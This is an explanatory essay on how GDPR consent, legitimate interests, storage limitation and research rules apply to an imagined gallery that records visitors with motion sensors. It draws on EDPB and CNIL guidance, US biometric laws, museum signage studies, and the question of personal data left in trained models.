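The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of someone's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) illustrate how strict each of these conditions is.

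Consent is freely given only if people can refuse or change their minds without being worse off. The EDPB gives the example of an app that asks for access to the phone's motion sensor, which it does not need, and works less well once the user withdraws permission. The EDPB concludes that the consent was never valid and that the company has to delete the movement data. Employees can rarely refuse their employer freely, so the gallery should not rely on its attendants' consent. Consent is also an unlikely basis for public authorities, including many city museums, because of the same imbalance of power.

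Under this condition, a gallery also could not make free entry conditional on agreeing to a skeleton log, because the EDPB holds that consent cannot be required in exchange for a service. Darzentas, Cameron and colleagues (2022), in *Data-inspired co-design for museum and gallery visitor experiences*, suggest that visitors could exchange personal data with a museum, as well as donating money. A visitor may still volunteer her data in this way.

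Specific consent means a separate answer for each purpose. If the imagined gallery asks for a single yes to cover live effects, audience research and the sale of recordings, the consent is not valid. For consent to be informed, the gallery must tell people at least who the controller is, what data it wants to collect and why, and that they can withdraw their consent. Consent is unambiguous if the person does something deliberate that nobody could mistake for another action. Silence, a pre-ticked box or carrying on as before does not count.

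The gallery also has to ask before it starts recording, be able to prove that each person agreed, and make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. The EDPB gives the example of a music festival that asks online ticket buyers whether it may use their contact details for marketing. Buyers can agree with one click at any hour but can withdraw only by phoning during office hours, which breaks the rule on withdrawal even though the call is free.

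The gallery would normally need explicit consent to recognise people by their faces or gait. This means an express statement, such as a signed form or a recorded "I agree". A gesture can be enough for ordinary consent but probably not for explicit consent.

Several other parts of the law resemble consent, and operators often confuse them with it:

| | What it is | What happens if the visitor does nothing |
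|---|---|---|
| Consent | The visitor's permission, which serves as a legal basis | The gallery may not record her |
| Notice | Information that the gallery owes her whatever its legal basis | She has been informed but has agreed to nothing |
| Legitimate interests | A legal basis that does not need her permission | The gallery may record her if its reasons outweigh her interests |
| Right to object | Her right to demand that the gallery stop, if it relies on legitimate interests or a public task | The recording continues |

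An operator has to choose its legal basis in advance. If the consent it obtained turns out to be invalid, the EDPB does not allow it to claim afterwards that it was relying on legitimate interests.

### Whether walking past a sign is consent

Many venues put up a sign saying that anyone who enters agrees to being filmed. In its guidelines on video devices, the EDPB rejects this reading in most cases, because walking into a marked area is not in itself a statement or clear affirmative action. Organisations outside Europe still rely on this reading, which museum researchers call implicit consent. Inferring consent would be fair if the visitor saw the sign, understood it, could reasonably have stayed away, and meant to agree by entering.

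The Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, has tested the first two of these conditions. For *Gaining Visitor Consent for Research* (2002), Gutwill put up signs with a large photograph of a video camera at an exhibit that researchers were filming. In a pilot with 18 visitors, nine noticed the sign and only three said they had read and understood it. The museum then roped off the exhibit so that people had to walk past a sign to get in. Of 212 adults questioned as they left, 184 had noticed the sign and 160, or 75%, had understood it.

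In the follow-up study, *Gaining Visitor Consent for Research II*, Gutwill (2003) added small signs to the exhibits and ropes, and a blinking light to the camera. This time, 197 of 200 adults knew that the museum was recording them. Sindorf, Gutwill and Garcia-Luis (2015) later tried six arrangements with signs in three languages, and in the best one, 92% of visitors knew about the recording. A big headline, a realistic picture of a camera and a colourful background made the sign easier to notice.

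The imagined gallery would find these results hard to match, since its room is dark and its sensors do not look like cameras. Even if it matched the follow-up study's rate, about nine of its 600 daily visitors would not know about the recording. At the 2015 rate, the number would be about 48. With the ropes and signs used in the first study, about 150 would not have understood. The follow-up also set a lower bar than the first study, because visitors can know that a camera is running without understanding what the museum will do with the video.

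The signs did little to help people avoid being recorded. The museum had put one at its main entrance so that visitors could choose not to enter, but only 18% mentioned it when researchers asked how they knew about the recording. Most people found out at the exhibit, after they had paid and brought the children in.

The interviews are also a reason to doubt that entering means agreeing to be recorded. In the first study, 22 of the visitors who had understood the sign said the recording bothered them, two of them "a lot", but all 22 had gone in. One woman who had not understood the sign was also bothered a lot, but said she would still go in if her children wanted to try the exhibit.

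Of the 52 people who had not understood the sign, 44 were not bothered at all by being recorded, two would have avoided the exhibit, and none asked the researchers to erase the tape. But this was a science museum that had promised to blur their faces in any video it showed to outsiders. They might have felt differently about a gallery that stored their joint positions and planned to sell that data.

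Better signs also had a drawback for the research. After the museum added them, staff noticed more visitors remarking to each other that they were on camera. In the first study, five of the eight people who had not understood the sign and minded being filmed said they could not "play around" as freely on video.

The inference from entering to agreeing gets weaker as people have less say in whether they enter:

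| Situation | Did she see and understand the sign? | Could she have stayed away? | What her entry most likely shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticketed show | Probably, if the notice came before payment | Yes, but at a cost if she finds out at the door | She wants to see the show |
| Free gallery | Perhaps, though people drift in | Usually, if other rooms have no sensors | She is curious, or it is raining |
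| Station concourse | Probably not in the rush hour | No | She has a train to catch |
| School class | The teacher may have; younger children have not | Hardly | The school chose the trip |
| Friend of someone who agreed | Often not, because the other person booked | Only by spoiling the outing | She came with her friend |

Pressure from friends to consent is easy to overlook. The EDPB gives the example of a sports club that wants to film a whole team to analyse its technique. Consent will often be invalid, because athletes may agree only to avoid letting their teammates down. Similarly, if one of four friends refuses consent at the gallery door, the other three have to wait, go in without her or persuade her to change her mind.

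### Ways to ask and ways to refuse

A gallery can ask for consent when it sells tickets, with a separate question for each purpose. To apply a visitor's answers to the right person in the room, the system has to link her ticket to her track, which attaches her name to a track otherwise labelled only "visitor 417". This method also reaches only the person who books. If half of the 600 visitors come as couples and one partner buys both tickets, 150 people are not asked.

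Separate sessions would avoid the link. The gallery could record between 11:00 and 12:00, switch off the log for the next hour and let people book either session. It would not need to know who had refused, because it would record nobody in the second session. The EDPB accepts a choice between two versions of a service if the same organisation offers both and they are genuinely equivalent, so the unrecorded session could not be at a much less convenient time, such as eight in the morning.

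With a marked active zone, a visitor steps onto a lit part of the floor to play with the installation and steps off to stop. The system responds only to people inside the zone. If a sign explains exactly what stepping in means, doing so comes close to a clear affirmative action, though toddlers will still run in without agreeing to anything. Leaving the zone is as easy as entering it. However, a camera used to detect entry usually also films people outside the zone, and a microphone picks up voices from across the room. A pressure mat could switch on the sensors without filming anybody first. The EDPB similarly recommends that people trigger face recognition at a door themselves, for example by pushing a button.

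A sensor-free route lets people refuse by walking another way, without having to explain themselves or be recognised by the system. The EDPB requires a concert hall that uses face recognition to provide a separate entrance where staff scan tickets, and the biometric entrance must not capture anyone who has not agreed. This approach fails if the sensor-free route is longer, has stairs or misses the artwork, and the imagined gallery has only one room. Choosing the route with sensors does not amount to consent, so the gallery would still have to ask the people who take it.

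Museums have used wearable tags for longer. According to Gutwill, Crowley and Callanan stopped all visitors as they entered the Children's Discovery Museum of San Jose, explained their research and gave a sticker to those who signed a consent form. The sticker colours showed the children's ages. A camera operator started recording when someone with a sticker reached an exhibit, and had to stop whenever someone without one joined in.

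That happens often in a crowd. If 90% of visitors wear a sticker and each decides independently, the chance that two people in the same zone both have one is 81%. The chance that all 25 people in the imagined gallery have one is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%. If 99% of visitors wear one, the chance for all 25 is still only 78%. The real chances would be somewhat higher, because families tend to decide together. Software could instead erase everyone without a sticker, but it would have to detect and follow them first. Tags for people who refuse have the same weakness, and they also require those people to show others that they refused.

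Phone-based privacy assistants let people make the choice on a device they already carry. In 2020 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University released IoT Assistant, an app that lists registered sensors nearby, shows what they collect and points to any choices the operator offers. The EDPB encourages operators to put their cameras on digital maps. In a fuller version, the visitor would set her preferences once and her phone would send them to each building she enters. The building would then have to identify which visitor is carrying the phone. It could follow the phone's signal, which creates another way to track her, or recognise her face, which requires a template. The app also can't show sensors that operators haven't registered, and it does nothing for visitors without a phone.

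People can also give or refuse consent with a gesture. The EDPB accepts waving at a smart camera as consent if clear information explains what the wave means, and suggests asking people to repeat the wave to confirm. But in a room where raising a hand brightens the wall, visitors will also wave just to change the lighting. The gallery would need a movement that nobody makes by accident, such as crossing both arms for three seconds, and an alternative for people who cannot make it. Even then, the camera has to film and analyse people to detect that they are refusing.

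Separate sessions and a small active zone suit the imagined gallery best of these options, because neither requires the system to identify people who refuse consent.

### Withdrawing from a log without names

*I & AI: Mirror*, an installation at Inspace in Edinburgh, turns what visitors say into images and uses a depth sensor to animate them. According to the privacy notice, Inspace's *I & AI*, the system saves a transcript of the speech but not the sound, and the transcript's time stamp is the only identifier. Visitors who want to withdraw can speak to exhibition staff or email the artist. They have to provide the time stamp or describe what they said so that the artist can find and delete their words. The organisers delete all the data when the exhibition ends.

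This is more care than many operators take, but a visitor who wants a remark removed must still remember, perhaps days later, at what minute she spoke, or repeat the remark to a stranger. The organisers cannot easily check that the words were hers. If she emails them, they can also connect her name with the transcript, which they could not do before.

By the EDPB's criteria the transcript may well be personal data, although Inspace describes the data as anonymised at the point of collection. If a description of what someone said is enough to find their entry, a friend who was standing next to them could find it too. Offering to delete the transcript was therefore the right decision. The notice is also unclear about movement, because it first states that the system saves no motion data on any device, and later that voice and motion data "are stored locally only". A visitor could not tell from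 this what they were agreeing to.

When an operator removes identifiers but promises a right to withdraw, the data of a person who withdraws can be hard to find. Under the GDPR, a controller does not have to keep identifying data just to answer requests, but someone who supplies extra information can still exercise her rights. The EDPB suggests that a person who wants her footage from a shopping mall with 30,000 visitors a day should say when she was there to within about an hour. In the imagined gallery, 75 people arrive in an average hour and about 25 are already inside, so knowing the hour of her visit would narrow the search to some 100 tracks, and knowing the minute she entered would narrow it to one or two.

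The gallery could instead give each visitor a slip with a random code as she leaves and store the same code with her track. She could then enter the code on her phone to delete the track without giving her name. The system would have to match each slip to the right person at the exit, and anyone who found a discarded slip could delete or perhaps view the record of that visit. The codes would also make the log easier to link to people. Still, they would make withdrawing consent almost as easy as giving it, which emailing the artist probably would not.

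If a visitor withdraws her consent, it remains valid for what the gallery did with her data beforehand, so deleting the data does not require the gallery to undo an image that her words had already produced.

### Children and school classes

The GDPR sets a minimum age for consent only for online services offered directly to children. That age is 16, and member states can lower it to 13. An interactive room is not an online service, so the age at which a child can agree to a recording there depends on national law and on how well the child understands the request. A parent has to decide for younger children.

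Canada's privacy commissioner published a children's privacy code on 20 October 2026. According to the Canadian Privacy Law Blog's *Canada's New Children's Privacy Code* (2026), parents should consent for children up to 12, and children should also get a simple explanation from the age of six. From 13, young people can generally consent for themselves if they are capable of doing so. The code interprets PIPEDA, the federal private-sector privacy law, but is not itself a law. A gallery that followed the code would need at least two versions of its sign about recording, including one for younger children that uses mostly pictures.

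It is easy to ask parents for consent when they are present. In *Mobile Sensing, BYOD and Big Data Analytics*, Moussouri and Roussos (2014) describe how they approached 46 families in the queue at London Zoo, explained their study and gave each family a phone that logged its position every second. All 46 families agreed to take part. Complete records exist for 90 people, of whom 18 were under five and too young to have a view on taking part. The families also got free entry, which may help to explain why none refused. The EDPB does not forbid incentives, and a family that refused could still have bought a ticket.

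Pupils on school trips arrive without their parents. Researchers at Oregon State University, preparing to record visitors at the Hatfield science centre, planned to inform local school superintendents, who would tell the parents. The researchers would then assume parental consent for every pupil with a signed permission slip for the trip. This would not be valid consent under the GDPR, because a parent who signs a slip for a bus ride and a museum visit has not specifically agreed to a recording. A separate yes-or-no question on the same slip, stating the gallery's name and purpose, would be much better.

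The school would also need a plan for the children whose parents say no. The EDPB accepts that pupils can freely agree to appear in a school magazine if refusing doesn't disadvantage them. Sitting in the corridor while the rest of the class plays with light and sound would visibly disadvantage a child. The simplest solution for a class is to run the installation with the log switched off.

### Legitimate interests and the right to object

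The EDPB's *Video devices & data protection* (2026) calls consent suitable for filming only in exceptional cases, because cameras typically film many people at once and all of them would have to agree. A private camera operator will more often rely on legitimate interests, which requires it to show that its interest is lawful, clear and real, that it cannot achieve the same goal less intrusively, and that the interests of the people it records do not override its own.

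The live part of the imagined installation has a good chance of passing, because the artwork cannot function without sensing people and can delete the data on each movement almost at once. An archive of skeleton data for sale would probably fail at the second step, because a company that wants to train movement models can record volunteers instead.

The third step depends on whether a neutral outsider would expect monitoring in such a place, and the EDPB states that signs have no bearing on this. Otherwise any operator could create the expectation by announcing the monitoring. People can expect monitoring at a cash machine, but they can expect to be free of it in places for leisure, such as parks and cinemas. A gallery seems closer to a cinema, although visitors to an installation that obviously reacts to them must expect some kind of sensor.

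Anyone the gallery records on this basis can object for reasons connected with her own situation, and the gallery must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If the purpose is direct marketing, she needs no reason. According to the EDPB, monitoring identifiable people without compelling grounds is lawful only if the operator can stop the camera processing a person's data immediately on request, or if it monitors a closed area that people are not entitled to enter as citizens and admits them only after they have approved. A private gallery might use the second option, but a station could not.

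The French regulator CNIL reached much the same view about "augmented" cameras, whose software analyses people automatically but does not identify them. IAPP's *CNIL draft recommendation on smart cameras* reports that CNIL, in its January 2022 draft, ruled out legitimate interests as a legal basis for cameras that sort people by age, gender or apparent emotion to show them advertisements, and could find no other suitable basis. According to *CNIL’s position on “smart” cameras in public spaces*, CNIL's final position that July was that deployments should be assessed case by case, but that most would need a law or regulation to authorise them.

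CNIL's *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024) explains that people must be able to object at any time, but augmented cameras film everyone who passes and usually can neither exclude those who have objected nor pause for them. If an operator cannot offer an effective way to object, it needs a legal text that sets the right aside, justifies doing so and provides safeguards. CNIL now accepts that a public body can adopt such a text itself within its own powers, except for policing, but a private gallery cannot.

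In July 2025, CNIL applied the same reasoning to cameras that estimate customers' ages before they buy restricted goods. Lewis Silkin's *Surveillance or safeguard* (2025) summarises CNIL's objection that customers could not exercise their right to object, because they would have to submit to facial analysis to make a purchase.

CNIL allows an operator to exclude the right to object if the system produces only anonymous, aggregate statistics and is not used to make immediate decisions. Objecting must also be unworkable or likely to distort the results, unless the statistics are necessary for a task in the public interest. CNIL gives the example of a metro operator that measures crowding and shows passengers which carriages are emptier. The imagined gallery could probably use this exemption for hourly zone counts. An alert that sends an attendant to a crowded corner looks more like an immediate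 decision, and a wall that lights up when someone raises an arm produces no statistics.

This is strict and leads to some odd results. A gallery must give visitors a working way to object to a harmless light effect, but may not have to give them one for a permanent count of everyone in the building. However, the count keeps no information about any individual, and visitors can avoid the light effect if the gallery confines it to a marked zone.

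### American rules on signs, signatures and observation

Since July 2021, New York City has required shops, restaurants and places of entertainment, including museums, to put up a clear sign at every customer entrance if they collect customers' biometric identifiers. The rule also forbids them to sell the data, but it does not require them to ask for consent or offer a way to enter without biometric collection. Madison Square Garden has used face recognition to turn away lawyers whose firms were suing its owner, which a sign would not have prevented.

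Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a private organisation to tell people in writing what biometric data it is collecting, why and for how long, and then to obtain their written release. An electronic signature has been enough since 2024. Damages are $1,000 per person for negligence and $5,000 for intentional or reckless violations, so a gallery that negligently took face templates from 600 visitors in one day could owe $600,000.

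In the leading case, *Rosenbach v. Six Flags*, a mother had bought her 14-year-old son a season pass to a Six Flags amusement park online. Her lawsuit alleged that the park scanned his thumb during a school trip without a release from either of them. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that people can sue over such a violation without showing any further harm. Shoppers in Cadillac Fairview's malls have had no comparable right.

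The two American laws depend on the type of identifier, whereas the GDPR applies to any personal data:

| What a private gallery does | New York City | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes face templates to recognise returning visitors | Sign at every customer entrance | Written release from each visitor | Normally explicit consent from everyone in view |
| Stores skeletons without trying to recognise anyone | Probably nothing under this rule | Probably nothing under this Act | A legal basis, notice and respect for visitors' rights |

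Researchers follow separate rules. In the United States, the Common Rule governs research on people that federal agencies fund or conduct. It exempts the observation of public behaviour from most of its requirements, even when researchers record it. The exemption applies if nobody could readily work out who the subjects are, or if disclosing the data would not put them at risk of legal trouble or harm their finances, education, jobs or reputation. Otherwise, an ethics committee has to review how the researchers protect the data. For children, the exemption applies only if the researchers take no part in the activities they observe.

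These conditions suit a researcher taking notes better than a room that records people with sensors. A skeleton log contains no names, but research on gait and virtual reality suggests that its subjects may still be identifiable. An installation that changes the lights to see how people react does more than observe, so the exemption arguably does not cover it. The Exploratorium had an ethics committee approve its signs rather than assuming that it could use visitors' conversations freely.

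### Artworks that explain themselves afterwards

Full disclosure on entry can spoil an artwork that depends on surprise. In *Ulrike and Eamon Compliant* (2009), by the British group Blast Theory, participants walked through Venice taking phone calls that cast them as one of two real militants, and then faced an interviewer. Afterwards they watched the next participant's interview through a one-way mirror, and so learned that someone could have watched their own. A consent form that mentioned the mirror would have spoiled this discovery.

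Steve Benford and colleagues examined such works in *The Ethical Implications of HCI's Turn to the Cultural* (2015), which draws on a workshop with artists, curators, commissioners and researchers. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) often work with artists and have to satisfy a university ethics committee. Artists may want to unsettle people or cross accepted boundaries, which conflicts with the standard procedure of explaining everything in advance and collecting a signature. Benford and colleagues argue for dealing with ethical problems during and after an experience as well as before it. For example, an artist could warn people in general terms that the work may be uncomfortable, make it easy to walk out, explain afterwards what happened and let participants remove their data.

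This argument is more persuasive as a defence of surprise than of secret recording. Theatre audiences accept not knowing the plot, but they know they are in a theatre. A gallery can tell visitors that sensors will record their movements without revealing how the room will respond. Very few works depend on the audience not knowing about the recording. Those that do are hard to reconcile with the GDPR, because the gallery must inform people when it collects their data and, if it relies on consent, obtain it first.

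One compromise is to ask visitors about storage as they leave. The room would react to them on the basis of legitimate interests, with a short notice at the door, and hold each track in temporary memory. At the exit, each visitor would see a replay of her tracked skeleton and decide whether the gallery may keep the track. If she did nothing, the system would delete it. She would understand the request far better than she could have 20 minutes earlier, and it would be a better question than most consent forms ask. A strict regulator might still object that the gallery had collected the track for research before she agreed. The system would also have to show each replay to the right person.

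### Whether consent is a fiction

The American legal scholar Daniel Solove thinks that most consent to the use of personal data is fictional. In *Murky Consent* (2024) he criticises both the American approach, which infers agreement when people do not opt out, and the European one, which requires them to say yes. He argues that even people who click "I agree" face too many requests to read, cannot foresee what a company will do with their data or what others will infer from it, and often have no real alternative. The EDPB accepts part of this argument, writing that people who face many requests every day stop reading them.

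Solove proposes that the law keep consent but treat it as "murky", somewhere between valid and worthless. Consent would then give an organisation only a weak and limited licence. The organisation would also owe people duties that they could not waive, such as to be loyal to them, to respect their reasonable expectations and not to expose them to unreasonable risk. In the imagined gallery, a visitor's consent might permit a study of how people move around the room, but not the sale of her gait data to an insurer, even if the consent form allowed it.

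His complaint that people do not pay attention arguably fits websites better than rooms. A visitor may meet only one such request in an afternoon, can ask an attendant about it and can see the sensor. The Exploratorium got nearly all its visitors to notice that it was recording them, which few websites could match. These differences do not help with predicting how the data could be used later. Even if a visitor reads every word, neither she nor the gallery can know what software will be able to infer from her joint data in 2036.

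Another reply is that duties leave the decision to organisations and courts. Some people would happily let an artist record their movements, and others would object to even the most careful study. A judge who asks what is reasonable will overlook both preferences. This is a good reason to give people a real choice wherever possible. Solove's proposal allows this because his duties would limit what the gallery can do once someone consents, without forcing anyone to consent.

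Duties also protect people only if somebody notices when an organisation breaks them, and shoppers in Cadillac Fairview's malls found out about the face analysis only by accident. A visitor who is asked for consent at least learns about the recording.

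## How long logs may be kept and what else they may be used for

Two GDPR rules govern how long an operator may keep a lawfully recorded audience log and what else it may do with it. Under purpose limitation, the operator must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Under storage limitation, it may keep data that identify people for only as long as those purposes require. Neither rule applies to a log that is anonymous by the test described earlier.

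### Why a deadline needs a purpose

Storage limitation follows from purpose limitation, because nobody can work out how long data are needed without knowing what they are needed for. If the imagined gallery keeps skeletons "to improve our services", it could defend a week, a year or 30 years, since it can always improve its services. If it keeps them so that a technician who comes every Monday can find out why tracking fails near the door, it needs them for a week. The gallery must also tell visitors how long it keeps their data, or how it decides, which it can't do honestly without a definite purpose.

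An organisation can use data for a legitimate purpose and still break the law by keeping them afterwards. In April 2018 the Hungarian internet provider Digi had a server fault and copied the details of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but forgot to delete the copy, and in September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed the data of about 322,000 people. The EU's Court of Justice held in October 2022 that copying customer data to test and correct errors could be compatible with the original purpose of providing the service. Keeping the copy after the tests ended breached the principle of storage limitation. A gallery would make the same mistake if a developer copied visitors' skeleton-tracking data to investigate a fault and didn't delete the copy after fixing it.

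### Deadlines in Europe, Illinois and Texas

The GDPR does not set a number of days for keeping logs. The closest guidance to a fixed limit is in the European Data Protection Board's 2019 guidelines on video devices, which expect operators to delete video after a few days in most cases, ideally automatically. According to Clarip's *EDPB Issues Guidance on Video Under GDPR*, the longer an operator keeps video beyond 72 hours, the stronger its reasons must be. The guidelines give the example of a small shop that films to catch vandals. The owner would normally notice damage the same day, so 24 hours is enough unless the shop closes for a weekend or a holiday.

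Clarip adds that blurring a picture counts as erasing it if nobody can recover the original. This is hard to guarantee because neural networks have recognised people in blurred images, so a gallery would be safer deleting the file.

Two American states set firmer deadlines, but only for biometric identifiers such as face geometry and voiceprints. Illinois requires private organisations to obtain a written release and publish a retention schedule. They must destroy an identifier once it has served the purpose they collected it for, or three years after the person's last interaction with them, whichever comes first. Texas requires organisations that capture identifiers for a commercial purpose to destroy them within a reasonable time, and no later than one year after that purpose ends.

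These deadlines depend heavily on how the gallery words its purpose. Take a visitor who comes once, on 1 March 2026, and whose face template the gallery keeps to recognise her if she returns:

| Stated purpose | Illinois deadline | Texas deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise returning visitors until the exhibition closes on 30 June 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 30 June 2027 at the latest |
| Recognise returning visitors, with no end date | 1 March 2029 | No fixed date |

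Texas's one-year deadline for deleting biometric identifiers starts only when the purpose for collecting them ends, so it never starts if the purpose is open-ended. Illinois avoids this problem by adding a second deadline that doesn't depend on the purpose. Neither law is likely to cover the gallery's skeleton data, since neither lists joint positions as identifiers.

### A retention schedule for the imagined gallery

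Suppose the gallery tells visitors from the start that it records them to run the artwork, repair faults, learn which routes people take and what they ask about, and report attendance to its funders. Each layer of the log then gets its own deadline:

| Layer | Longest period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and face-camera frames | 2 seconds, in working memory | The artwork reacts to the current gesture and needs nothing older |
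| Skeletons | 7 days | The technician comes every Monday and needs examples of that week's faults |
| Paths with random codes | 30 days | The curator compares routes once a month and then keeps only counts |
| Sound and transcripts | 1 minute | The software needs this long to count a topic, and the artist does not need to know who raised it |
| Hourly zone counts | No limit, if the figures are anonymous | Funders compare attendance over many years |
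| Backups | 7 days, for paths and counts only | The gallery must be able to recover from a failed disk |

Seven days of skeletons cover about six opening days, or 3,600 visits. A thief who copied them would get a fiftieth of the 180,000 visits in a full year's log. The gallery could keep far less by saving skeletons only around a fault. If tracking breaks for 30 visitors a day and the software saves 30 seconds each time, it keeps 15 minutes of movement a day instead of 200 hours.

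Backups extend every other retention period. If the gallery deletes a path after 30 days but a backup made the night before is kept for another week, the path exists for 37 days, and the notice to visitors should give that figure. After restoring a backup, the gallery has to run its deletions again, or old paths will reappear. Skeletons are better left out of backups for these reasons, and also because losing a week of fault recordings does little damage.

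Some events justify keeping part of a log for longer. If a visitor falls and may claim compensation, for example, the gallery can copy the relevant few minutes, record the reason, and keep the copy until the claim is settled. It should continue deleting everything else as usual.

A drawback of the schedule is that the gallery has no old frames to examine if it discovers a detection fault months later. It could test for such faults directly by asking a few volunteers of different ages and heights to walk through the room once a month.

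### The compatibility test

The GDPR allows some uses that an organisation did not think of when it collected the data. To decide whether a new purpose is compatible with the original one, the organisation has to consider at least five factors:

- any link between the two purposes
- the setting in which it collected the data, including its relationship with the people concerned and what they could reasonably expect
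- the nature of the data, especially whether they reveal things like health
- the possible consequences for those people
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing identifiers with codes

The law does not specify how much weight each factor in the test carries. An organisation also cannot use the test to extend consent beyond the use visitors agreed to, so the gallery normally has to ask them again before it uses their data for something else.

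Now suppose the gallery had announced much less, namely that it recorded skeletons and facial reactions to run and repair the installation, and that it relied on legitimate interests. Someone then proposes three new uses:

| | Redesigning the room | Training a gesture-recognition model | Selling reaction data to an advertiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link with running the room | Close | Close if the model is for this room, weak if it is for sale | None |
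| What visitors could expect | Probably this | Perhaps, for this room only | Not this |
| Nature of the data | Paths | Full skeletons, which may reveal an illness | Faces and inferred moods |
| Consequences | A bench moves | Traces of a visitor may remain in the model | Companies may profile or target her |
| Possible safeguards | Convert paths to counts, then delete them | Train on site and delete the skeletons | A contract that visitors cannot enforce |
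| Likely result | Compatible | Compatible only for this room, and arguable even then | Incompatible |

Using the logs to redesign the room can also be justified as a statistical use. The GDPR presumes that such uses are compatible with the original purpose, as long as the results are aggregate and nobody uses them to make decisions about a particular person. A map of crowded corners meets both conditions.

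Training is the hardest of the three uses to judge, because it depends on what the gesture-recognition model is for. A model that helps this room notice a raised arm continues the original purpose, but if the gallery licensed a model to shops, visitors would be supplying data without pay for a product with little connection to the artwork beyond the sensors that recorded them. Even the first use would be hard to justify under legitimate interests if recordings of volunteers would work as well.

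The advertiser fails nearly every criterion. The gallery might still sell a statement such as "more visitors smiled at the second film than at the first" if the figures were anonymous, but it would have to justify analysing visitors' faces to produce them.

All three uses require the gallery to inform the people concerned before it uses their data for a new purpose, but it cannot contact most of its former visitors, and a new sign reaches only new ones. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case about body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm, that filming people counts as collecting data directly from them. The GDPR's exception for cases where informing people would take disproportionate effort does not cover data collected directly. A gallery will therefore often find it easier to change the sign, collect new data and delete the old log when its retention period ends.

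### When the police ask

The gallery needs a separate legal ground to hand data to the police, so it cannot settle a police request by weighing the five factors. The EDPB's guidelines on video devices give two examples. If the police ask for a shop's recording of someone stealing a wallet, the shop relies on a legal obligation, which has to come from national law. If a shopkeeper sees something suspicious in the footage and sends it to the police unasked, the usual basis is legitimate interests, and the shopkeeper normally needs a reasonable suspicion that somebody has committed a crime.

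A police officer who asks for logs at the front desk may have no power to demand them. The gallery should find out which law the request relies on and hand over only what that law covers. A request for the tracks of everyone in zone 7 between 14:00 and 15:00 may cover 31 people, 30 of whom have nothing to do with the matter.

Under pressure, both staff and the authorities can misuse records collected for another purpose. In late 2021, a man died after falling as he left a restaurant in Mainz, Germany. Police looking for witnesses obtained the details of 21 guests through Luca, an app that recorded restaurant visits for contact tracing during the pandemic. The guests had given their details under a German law that allowed the records to be used only to control infections, and the public prosecutor's office later apologised. A short retention period protects visitors better than a legal limit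 on use, because the gallery cannot hand over records it has already deleted.

### Research

The GDPR gives scientific research more freedom than most other uses of personal data. It presumes that research is compatible with whatever purpose the data was originally collected for, and it allows researchers to keep the data for longer, provided they protect the people concerned.

These privileges give organisations a reason to call any analysis research. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft adopted on 15 April, set out six factors that indicate genuine research: it follows a systematic method, keeps to ethical standards, aims at results that others can check, lets qualified researchers choose their questions independently, aims to add to society's knowledge or wellbeing, and has the potential to contribute something new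 to science. A project that meets all six can count as research without further argument, but if it misses some, the researchers have to explain why it should still count. Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026) gives 25 June as the end of the public consultation, and the final version of the guidelines may differ.

Whether work counts as research depends little on who pays for it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up studies bias in generative AI with a university, submits the project to an ethics board and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. The project counts as research even if the company profits from the results. In another example, a retailer's marketing staff analyse which groups of online customers buy what and how often they return. This analysis doesn't count as research because the staff share nothing, nobody independent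 reviews it and it serves only the company's commercial interests.

Most of what galleries do with visitor logs looks more like a retailer's work than research. A report for a sponsor on how long people stayed is audience measurement, however good the statistics are. A university study of how strangers avoid each other in the dark would probably qualify as research if it had an ethics committee's approval and the team planned to publish. The gallery could then share visitors' paths with the university, and the university could receive them, without either applying the compatibility test.

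Both would still need a legal basis. The EDPB warns against confusing the two requirements, and considers that an organisation can often rely on its original basis if that was legitimate interests or a public task. Consent is harder to reuse. For future studies, the gallery could ask for broad consent, which covers a defined area of research such as "how people move in shared spaces", or ask people again for each project. Asking again requires contact details that the gallery may have been trying not to collect.

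The draft does not accept longer storage for "generic scientific research purposes". To keep logs of 180,000 visits a year for longer, the gallery would have to name at least an area of research, show that a future project is reasonably foreseeable, decide which data it would need and review the decision regularly.

A visitor can normally have her data deleted. Researchers may refuse only if deletion would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and removing one path from 180,000 is unlikely to do either.

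The gallery could share the data the way a public agency does in another of the draft's examples. The agency holds coded records on school pupils, and approved researchers work on them remotely in a secure system. They can download aggregate results but not the records. With a similar system, the university could study the paths without holding a copy, which would make it much easier to delete the paths on time.

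### After a log has trained a model

If the gallery has used a log to train a model, deleting the log may not delete all the information taken from it. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output fits the examples, and some information about individual examples can remain in those weights.

Under EDPB Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, a model trained on personal data can be anonymous, but only if two risks are insignificant. The first is that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model itself. The second is that ordinary queries could produce such data, whether or not the user meant them to. A model built to reproduce a particular person, such as by imitating their voice, contains personal data.

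A small gesture classifier has a fairly good chance of passing. A year of skeletons contains about 622 billion numbers (180,000 visits of 3,456,000 each). A model with two million weights would have one weight for about every 311,000 numbers, so it cannot have stored the recordings as a whole, though it may have memorised a few unusual ones. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so somebody with a separate recording of Marta's movements during her visit might be able to test whether that visit was in the training data, which researchers call membership inference.

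A generative model that produces new movements is riskier. If only one visitor in the log walked with two sticks and a child on her back, a request for a figure like her could return movements very close to hers. The gallery would have to attack its own model before claiming that it was anonymous, and the attacks should be at least as good as any a buyer could attempt.

The Opinion also covers models trained on data the developer had no right to use. If personal data remain in the model, the unlawful training can make later use unlawful too, and a company that adopts somebody else's model should check where the data came from. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later operation, so the original violation does not affect that operation. The developer then keeps some benefit from breaking the law, but an authority can still punish the training itself and order the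 deletion of the dataset or the model.

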